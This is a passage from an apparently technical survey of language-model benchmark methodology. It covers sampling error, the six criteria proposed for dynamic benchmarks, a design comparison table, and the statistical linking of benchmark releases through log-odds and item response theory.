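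**Repeated runs** are a cheaper remedy because nobody has to write new tasks, but they remove only part of the error. Let V be the variance in difficulty between tasks, measured as the variance of the model's chance of success. Let W be the average variance from one attempt to the next on the same task. With K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the score is

V / n + W / (nK)

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. If V and W are equal in the household example, four attempts per task reduce the margin from 11 points to 9, but no number of attempts brings it below 8, because the 50 tasks might happen to suit the model.

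Fixing the **random seed** makes a test repeatable but not more accurate, because the seed may happen to produce unusually easy questions. Using several seeds gives a better estimate and shows how much scores depend on which questions are selected. A fixed seed guarantees less in a conversation, where a small difference in one reply can change all the later questions. In KIEval, the control model's scores differed between experiments despite a fixed seed and a temperature of zero.

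**Shared questions** help most when the aim is to compare two models. Suppose one model solves 156 of 200 tasks and another solves 144, a difference of six points. If they had different tasks, the margin on this difference would be 8.5 points, so it could easily be luck. If they had the same tasks, 136 of which both solved, the first model solved 20 that the second did not, and the second solved eight that the first did not. Only these 28 tasks matter for the comparison. The margin is

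1.96 · √(28 − 12² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.051

A six-point difference is then barely statistically significant. Fixed tests get this advantage automatically, as do LiveBench and generators with a common seed. Interviews lose much of it because candidates share only the seed questions.

LLMEval-Fair gives each model different questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same when they drew new samples, and that the relative scores had a variance of at most 1.68, which they call negligible. But that is a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, and five of the models in their main results score between 90.3 and 91.2, too close together to rank with confidence.

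None of these methods corrects bias. If an evaluator favours one style or a checking program rejects valid solutions, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Six criteria for dynamic benchmarks

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging a dynamic benchmark:

- **Correctness:** how well the benchmark's answers match the true ones.
- **Scalability:** how many questions it produces for each original question and each unit of cost.
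- **Collision:** how much its versions overlap. A second measure is the number of new versions it takes to reproduce all the questions of an old one.
- **Stable complexity:** how little the difficulty varies between versions.
- **Diversity:** how much the new questions differ from the originals and from one another.
- **Interpretability:** whether people can follow how the questions came about, so that they don't have to check every one.

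The table applies these criteria to the main designs, with an ordinary fixed test for comparison:

| Design | Correctness | Scalability | Collision | Stable complexity | Diversity | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Good if experts check it | Poor, new questions are expensive | Complete overlap | Constant | None between runs | Good |
| New material | Good with known answers | Depends on the supply | Depends on how much each release replaces | Varies with the source | Good across topics, less so in format | Good |
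| Secret question bank | Good after expert review | Expensive to build, cheap to sample | Low if the bank is large | Good with balanced samples | Good | Good only for insiders |
| Question generator | Very good | Very good | Low if there are enough settings | Good with fixed settings | Poor, structures repeat | Very good |
| Rewritten questions | Good for small changes, doubtful for new questions | Good | Rarely measured | Uncertain | Low for rewording, higher for new questions | Poor |
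| Interview | Follow-ups often have no answer key | Good, but each candidate adds grading costs | High for seed questions, lower for follow-ups | Varies between candidates | Good | Poor |
| Fixed tasks in an environment | Good, but checks can fail | Poor | Complete overlap | Constant if the software is | None between runs | Good |

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rate 22 individual benchmarks and give LiveBench and LiveCodeBench no credit on collision. Even if LiveBench keeps to its schedule, two consecutive monthly versions share about 83% of their questions. Chen and colleagues also give no credit on interpretability to any benchmark they class as generated by language models, including TreeEval and LLM-as-an-Interviewer.

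The criterion of stable complexity has a gap. Chen and colleagues define it as the variance of the difficulty Ψ across versions:

Stability = Var(Ψ(D_i))

If every new version is equally hard but all are harder than the original, the variance is zero and the benchmark looks perfectly stable. Comparing its scores with the old ones would still raise the same problem as with GSM-Symbolic.

The list also omits contamination resistance. Low collision comes closest, but it did not protect BeyondBench against training on its generator. The criteria cover only the questions and their answer keys, so a benchmark could meet all six and still use an evaluator that misjudges the replies.

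### Linking one release to the next

When a benchmark changes, a lower score can come from a weaker model or a harder test. The small drop in LiveBench's average scores after its first updates probably came from harder questions, since mostly the same models were tested on both versions. The cause is harder to identify when a new model is tested only on the new version.

Researchers often ignore the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, compared 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. They grouped snapshots of LiveCodeBench into major versions, assuming that difficulty stayed the same within each version. This may be acceptable for a broad survey, but two models' scores could differ by a few points only because the models were tested on different contest problems.

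The best way to connect two releases is to have some models take both. Suppose five older models average 72% on the first release and 64% on the second. A new model scores 66% on the second. Adding the eight points gives 74% on the old scale. But the same rule would turn a score of 95% into 103%, so statisticians usually work with log-odds instead:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The five models' averages on the two releases correspond to log-odds of 0.94 and 0.58, so the second release is harder by about 0.37 in log-odds. A score of 66% on the second release is then equivalent to 73.7% on the first, and 95% to 96.5%. The conversion is rough because it treats all questions in a release alike.

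Item response theory, which designers of school and university exams use, estimates the difficulty of each question separately. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question with difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

If two releases share some questions, those questions have the same b in both, which puts all the other questions on a common scale. A model tested only on the second release then gets an ability score comparable with those from the first. This method would suit LiveBench well, since most of its questions carry over from one month to the next. In interviews, testers could use the seed questions as the shared set, but not the follow-ups, which are different for every candidate.

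LLMEval-Fair takes a simpler approach and divides each model's score by that of a reference model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. GPT-5's score of 87.90 becomes 87.90 / 93.67 = 93.84%. This would correct for an easy or hard set of questions if the reference model had answered the same set. But the published relative scores all use the same figure of 93.67, even though each model got its own questions. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking or correct for some models getting easier questions than others. For the correction to work, the testers would have to run the reference model on every new set, which would double the number of answers they need.

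The evaluator also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable. Switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus would have raised LLaMA 2 70B's interview score by 12 points without any change in the model. Companies withdraw old models, so a long-running benchmark will eventually have to replace its evaluator. If the testers keep the conversations, they can regrade them with the new evaluator to put the old and new scores on the same scale. In KIEval, this would cost $21.55 per candidate at the old prices.

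Contamination can distort the link between two releases. The questions they share are the oldest in the second release, and newer models are the most likely to have trained on them. Such models do better on the shared questions than on the new ones, which makes the new questions look harder than they are. The correction then raises the scores of every model tested on the new release. To prevent this, testers can keep the shared questions secret and drop any that suddenly become much easier than the rest. They can also estimate difficulty with older open models whose weights predate the new questions.
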